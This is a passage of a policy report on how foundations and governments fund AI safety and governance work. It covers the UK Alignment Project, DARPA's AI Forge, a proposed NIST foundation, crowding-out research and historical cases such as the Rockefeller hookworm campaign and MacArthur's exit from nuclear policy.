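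*Effort to Create Fundraising Arm for NIST Advances in House* (Brazille, 2024) described a bipartisan bill to set up a "Foundation for Standards and Metrology". The following year, two Democratic and two Republican senators introduced a version, the *Expanding Partnerships for Innovation and Competitiveness Act* (U.S. Senate, 2025), which would direct NIST's head to establish the foundation. The foundation could collect gifts from Ford, MacArthur and others and pay for fellowships or research that helps NIST, without any single donor dealing with CAISI's staff.

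It would probably take a while to start. Congress authorised a similar foundation for the Energy Department in August 2022, and its first board took office in May 2024. The new foundation would also need strict rules on donors. If AI companies or their shareholders supplied most of the money, CAISSI would depend on the people whose products it tests, and the government would have the same conflicts of interest as private donors.

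Lending staff is probably the quickest legal route. The Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970 lets federal agencies borrow staff from universities, state governments and some non-profits for up to two years, which can be extended by another two. The agency and the employer agree on who pays the salary. The National Science Foundation has long filled many of its posts with university scientists this way. Companies can't take part, and a person must normally have worked for the lending organisation for at least 90 days, so a non-profit can't hire someone and immediately send them to NIST.

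A foundation could pay universities and non-profits $6 million a year to lend CAISSI 20 experts, at $300,000 each. If the centre has about 40 staff of its own, this would increase its workforce by half. The borrowed staff would still have to follow federal conflict-of-interest rules and answer to CAISSI's managers. But the arrangement would invite the same suspicion that Horizon's fellows faced, and a new director could end all the loans.

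### Britain's Alignment Project

The largest test of mixed funding so far is the Alignment Project, a research fund that UK AISI launched in July 2025. It supports alignment research, which is work on making AI systems do what people intend and stay under human control. It began with £15 million and had grown to more than £27 million (about $36 million) by February 2026.

The fund's public backers include UK AISI, Britain's research funding agencies and the Canadian and Australian governments. Its industry backers include Anthropic, Amazon Web Services (AWS), Microsoft and OpenAI, and its philanthropic backers include Schmidt Sciences and the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund. Most have not published how much they gave, but OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* puts the company's share at $7.5 million (about £5.6 million), roughly a fifth of the total. According to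 CIFAR, the Canadian research charity, Canada's AI safety institute offered up to $1 million for Canadian projects. At the launch, the UK government also promised up to £5 million in computing credits from AWS. Without the other figures, nobody outside the coalition can tell whether taxpayers paid for most of the fund or only a small part.

UK AISI ran the selection and received more than 800 applications from 42 countries, according to its *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. It judged them on relevance, feasibility, originality, practical use and the strength of the team, and shortlisted 101. It then paired each shortlisted applicant with one of its own researchers, who helped improve the proposal over a few weeks. UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025) says these researchers could not sit on the final panel, in case they favoured projects they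 had helped to shape. The panel made recommendations, and a selection board made the decisions. About 7% of applicants succeeded. If they shared the whole £27 million, they received an average of roughly £450,000 each.

Donors could still have some say. UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* allows each funder to score proposals by its own criteria. OpenAI says it did not influence the selection and its money paid for additional projects that had already passed review. That is a good arrangement, but it would be more convincing if UK AISI published which funder paid for which project.

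Two members of the advisory board also have ties to a funder or a grant recipient. The UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development* lists Zico Kolter, who chairs OpenAI's safety and security committee, and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio as members. Kolter was on the board before OpenAI gave any money. Bengio founded LawZero, a non-profit that won one of the grants. UK AISI says reviewers took conflicts of interest into account, and an advisory board may have no part in choosing grants, so these ties are a reason for more disclosure but not evidence of favouritism.

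LawZero is using its grant to develop a system it calls Scientist AI, in which one part proposes explanations and another checks them. The parts communicate in ordinary language so that people can follow the reasoning. Another grant went to the economists Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT, who study how rules and incentives could keep AI systems under control. Part of their project concerns memory, since a designer can make an AI system forget something, which an employer can't do with a human worker. At Stanford, Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli are testing a training method whose behaviour follows a known probability distribution. If it works on large models, developers could better predict what kind of model training will produce.

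These are mostly technical and theoretical projects. The fund accepts policy studies that fit its research priorities but bars spending on lobbying. A think tank that wants to criticise the British government's AI policy would be unwise to depend on it. A foundation that joined the fund would support AI safety more than AI governance.

The payment terms also favour large institutions. UK AISI usually pays monthly in arrears, after the grantee reports on its progress. On a £450,000 grant over 18 months, the grantee must cover about £25,000 of first-month costs before any money arrives. A university can do that easily, but a new non-profit may struggle to. Private funders usually pay in advance, so a foundation could help by lending small groups the first few months' costs.

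In February 2026 the government said a second round of the Alignment Project would open that summer. By August, UK AISI had written on its website that it was "unlikely to run a similar program in 2026", though it expected to offer other academic grants. It gave no reason. By then its chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, had left for Resolution, whose grant from Coefficient Giving is over four times the size of the Alignment Project. His departure may be unrelated to the decision.

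### AI Forge

In June 2026, the US government started AI Forge, a programme on some of the same problems. The defence research agency DARPA and the National Science Foundation run it jointly, with CAISSI's help. DARPA's *AI Forge* (2026) describes 15 research challenges in three areas: understanding how AI systems reach decisions, keeping them under control, and protecting them from attack. The agencies plan to revise the challenges every six months.

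Like foundations, DARPA (2026) justifies the spending by pointing out that companies neglect problems that offer no quick profit. But its main customers are the armed forces and intelligence agencies, and it chose the challenges with them and with AI companies. A project on how AI affects children or tenants would have little chance of funding.

| | Alignment Project | AI Forge |
|---|---|---|
| Who pays | Governments, companies and philanthropic funders | US government sponsors |
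| Who chooses | UK AISI's selection board, after a panel review | A governing council |
| Who can lead a project | Researchers at universities, non-profits and companies worldwide | US universities and military academies |
| Usual grant | £50,000 to £1m | Up to $1.5m in the first cycle, with computing on top |
| Usual length | 6 to 24 months | 12 months |
| Use of results | Terms vary by funder | Permissive open-source licences |

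A non-profit called Riverside Research handles applications and contracts for AI Forge. Each university may submit one proposal per cycle, and only US citizens and permanent residents may lead a project. The licence rule is a strength because it lets anyone use what the researchers produce. The restrictions on applicants leave gaps for foundations to fill. For example, neither a talented team in Toronto nor a non-profit like Redwood Research could lead a project.

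AI Forge will probably be smaller than the Alignment Project at first. DARPA said in a request for information that it expected to make "several" awards a year, worth $750,000 to $3 million or more each. Five awards at the first cycle's cap of $1.5 million would cost $7.5 million, about a fifth of the British fund. In August the programme had 129 universities in its network but no active projects. By November, AI Forge's *Accelerating AI breakthroughs for national security* had set out challenges for a second cycle and added a fourth research area, on how to justify continued trust in an AI system as conditions change.

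Government programmes can involve AI companies even when they exclude philanthropy. DARPA's *AI Forge* tells AI companies that taking part will improve their "national security credibility" and let them help shape how people verify future systems. A company may have useful knowledge, but it also gains if the government adopts tests that its models pass. Foundations could pay researchers with no role in the programme to check whether the tests are hard enough.

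### Could philanthropy start a public institution?

In the Alignment Project, a government led and donors joined. *Philanthropy's Urgent Opportunity to Create the Interim International AI Institution* (Harris and Deb, 2024) proposed the opposite order, with foundations setting up an international body at once rather than waiting for governments to agree on a permanent one. David Evan Harris is a Berkeley researcher who once worked at Meta, and Anamitra Deb works for the Omidyar Network, one of the foundations that might fund the body.

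The argument for foundations starts from the slow pace of legislation. AI companies can also threaten to leave a country that regulates them, as OpenAI's Sam Altman did over the EU's AI Act before changing his mind. Governments could resist such threats by acting together, but an international agency might take years or decades to create. Foundations can take risks with their money, so they could hire experts now, help governments coordinate their rules, and publish what they learn so that a permanent body could later copy what worked.

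Harris and Deb estimated that US private foundations granted more than $300 million to AI programmes from 2018 to 2023, about a third of it for governance. The governance figure is probably too low or leaves out some kinds of donor, because Open Philanthropy gave about $102 million to CSET alone in those years.

Governments moved faster than Harris and Deb assumed, at least on testing. Two months after their proposal appeared, the US hosted the first meeting of an international network of AI safety institutes. The network covers some of the coordination they proposed, and its members have official authority that a private body would lack. A philanthropic institution could still include countries with no institute of their own and keep going if a large member lost interest. But it could not make a company hand over a model, and governments that had no part in its design might refuse to take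 it over. A smaller version, such as a shared staff of experts for countries that ask for help, would avoid most of these problems.

### Would governments spend less?

Crowding out happens when one funder spends less because another has stepped in. If a foundation gives $10 million for model testing and Congress responds by cutting its own funding for testing by $6 million, testing gains only $4 million, and the other $6 million in effect goes to the Treasury.

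The best-known research on this concerns public grants to charities. In *Is Crowding Out Due Entirely to Fundraising?* (2011), the economists James Andreoni and Abigail Payne followed more than 8,000 American charities over time. Because a disaster may increase both grants and donations, they used statistical methods to isolate changes in grants that had causes unrelated to donors' generosity. Each extra dollar of government money reduced private donations by about 75 cents. Almost all of this drop happened because charities put less effort into fundraising after receiving a grant, rather than because donors saw the grant and decided to give less.

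Studies with other designs have found different results. Andreoni, Payne and Sarah Smith (2014) compared British charities that won grants from the National Lottery with others that had applied and failed. The grants did not reduce the winners' other income overall, and small charities benefited most, in some cases for years. Arjen de Wit and René Bekkers (2017) pooled the results of many studies. On average, an extra dollar from the government reduced private giving by 64 cents in experiments but increased it by 6 cents in data on real donations.

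Most of this research studies how private giving responds to public money, which is the reverse of the question here. Andreoni and Payne's 75 cents can't be used to predict how Congress would respond to foundation spending, because Congress has no fundraising to cut back. The closest evidence comes from foreign aid. Chunling Lu and colleagues (2010) estimated in *The Lancet* that governments in developing countries cut their own health spending by 43 cents to $1.14 for each dollar of health aid they received. When the aid went to non-governmental groups, governments spent more of their own money. Rajaie Batniji and Eran Bendavid later found that the cuts largely disappeared when they removed doubtful and extreme data.

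If the first estimates applied to AI, a $10 million gift to a government centre could raise total spending by as much as $5.7 million or cut it by as much as $1.4 million. That range is too wide to plan with, and a rich country's legislature may behave quite differently from a health ministry that relies on aid. CAISI also gets very little public money for a gift to displace. The greater danger is that Congress delays giving it a proper budget because donors seem to be handling the problem.

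A foundation can reduce this risk by paying for things the government would not have bought itself, such as an outside check on the government's tests. It can also tie its gift to public spending, for example by offering $1 for every new $2 that a legislature provides, so that a cut in public money would cost the centre private money too.

### The Rockefeller campaign against hookworm

In 1909 John D. Rockefeller pledged $1 million, perhaps $35 million in today's money, for a five-year campaign against hookworm in the American South. Hookworms live in the gut and cause anaemia, which leaves people tired and slows children's learning. They spread through soil polluted with human waste and usually enter the body through bare feet. The Rockefeller Sanitary Commission found that about 40% of the region's school-age children were infected.

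The commission worked through the health boards of 11 states, many of which had hardly any staff, rather than building and controlling its own clinics. It paid for an official in each state to run the campaign under the board's authority, and counties shared the cost of travelling clinics. Doctors treated hundreds of thousands of people, who could see the worms under a microscope and feel better within weeks. Voters therefore had good reason to support the work, and state spending on public health rose.

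When the commission closed at the end of 1914, state health departments took over. Another Rockefeller organisation continued to help counties set up health departments, and expected local taxpayers to pay a growing share. *Disease and Development* (Bleakley, 2007) compared areas that had started with more hookworm to areas that had started with less. School attendance and literacy rose more in the worst-affected areas after the campaign, and children who grew up there later earned more.

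The campaign aimed to eradicate hookworm, but five years was only long enough to prove that treatment worked and to strengthen the health boards. Many families still had no latrine, so people caught the disease again, and it remained common in parts of the South for decades.

AI governance lacks one of the campaign's main advantages, which was that farmers could tell the treatment had helped. Nobody notices an attack that a model test prevented, so politicians will get less credit for taking over such work. A foundation should therefore expect the handover to take longer and should publish results that legislators can understand.

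### MacArthur's exit from nuclear policy

MacArthur began to support work on peace and security in the 1980s and became the largest private funder of nuclear policy. Politico reported in 2021 that the foundation had recently provided 40–55% of the world's private funding for the field. MacArthur decided to stop that year, after an outside evaluation had found no clear path to the foundation's main goal, which concerned the material used in nuclear weapons. It offered about $30 million in final grants and planned to leave the field by the end of 2023.

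Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022 and made nuclear threats, just as think tanks were preparing to lose MacArthur, their biggest donor. Other foundations kept funding the work and some new money arrived. Longview, for instance, still runs a Nuclear Weapons Policy Fund. But no funder of MacArthur's size replaced it, and governments could hardly do so, because much of the work criticised their weapons policies.

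MacArthur had sensible reasons to leave a programme that wasn't reaching its goal, and it gave more than two years' notice. Its exit did harm mostly because it had supplied such a large share of the field's funding. If a funder that supplies half of a field's money leaves and everyone else increases their grants by a fifth, the field keeps 60% of its income. Coefficient supplied about 70% of specialised AI safety funding in 2025. If it left and the other funders made the same increase, the field would keep 36%.

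### When to start, hand over and stay

A foundation has the best reason to start work when a problem is urgent and no public body has the staff or duty to deal with it. This was true of model testing in early 2023 but is less true now, so a foundation that wants to pay for testing should first ask UK AISI or CAISI what they can't do. The answer might be tests in languages other than English, or a second opinion on a result that a company disputes.

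Handing work over to government makes sense once the methods are reliable and a public body has the legal authority and money to use them. The foundation should agree on a timetable with the government before the work starts. In a $10 million-a-year programme, it could pay the whole cost in the first year, then reduce its share by $2 million each year. Over five years the foundation would pay $30 million and the government $20 million, and the government would pay everything from the sixth year. If the government missed its first payment, the foundation would learn in the second year that the plan was failing, with time left to change it.

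By this standard, handing all model testing to CAISSI would be premature, because the centre has a small budget, no permanent director and no recent public reports on particular systems. The EU AI Office is a better candidate for some of the work because it has legal powers.

Private funders should keep paying for the government's harshest critics and for groups that check whether a government centre's tests are any good. A government can't credibly fund this work itself, and it may stop the funding after an election. These groups need steady support from several foundations, none giving so much that the field would collapse if it left.
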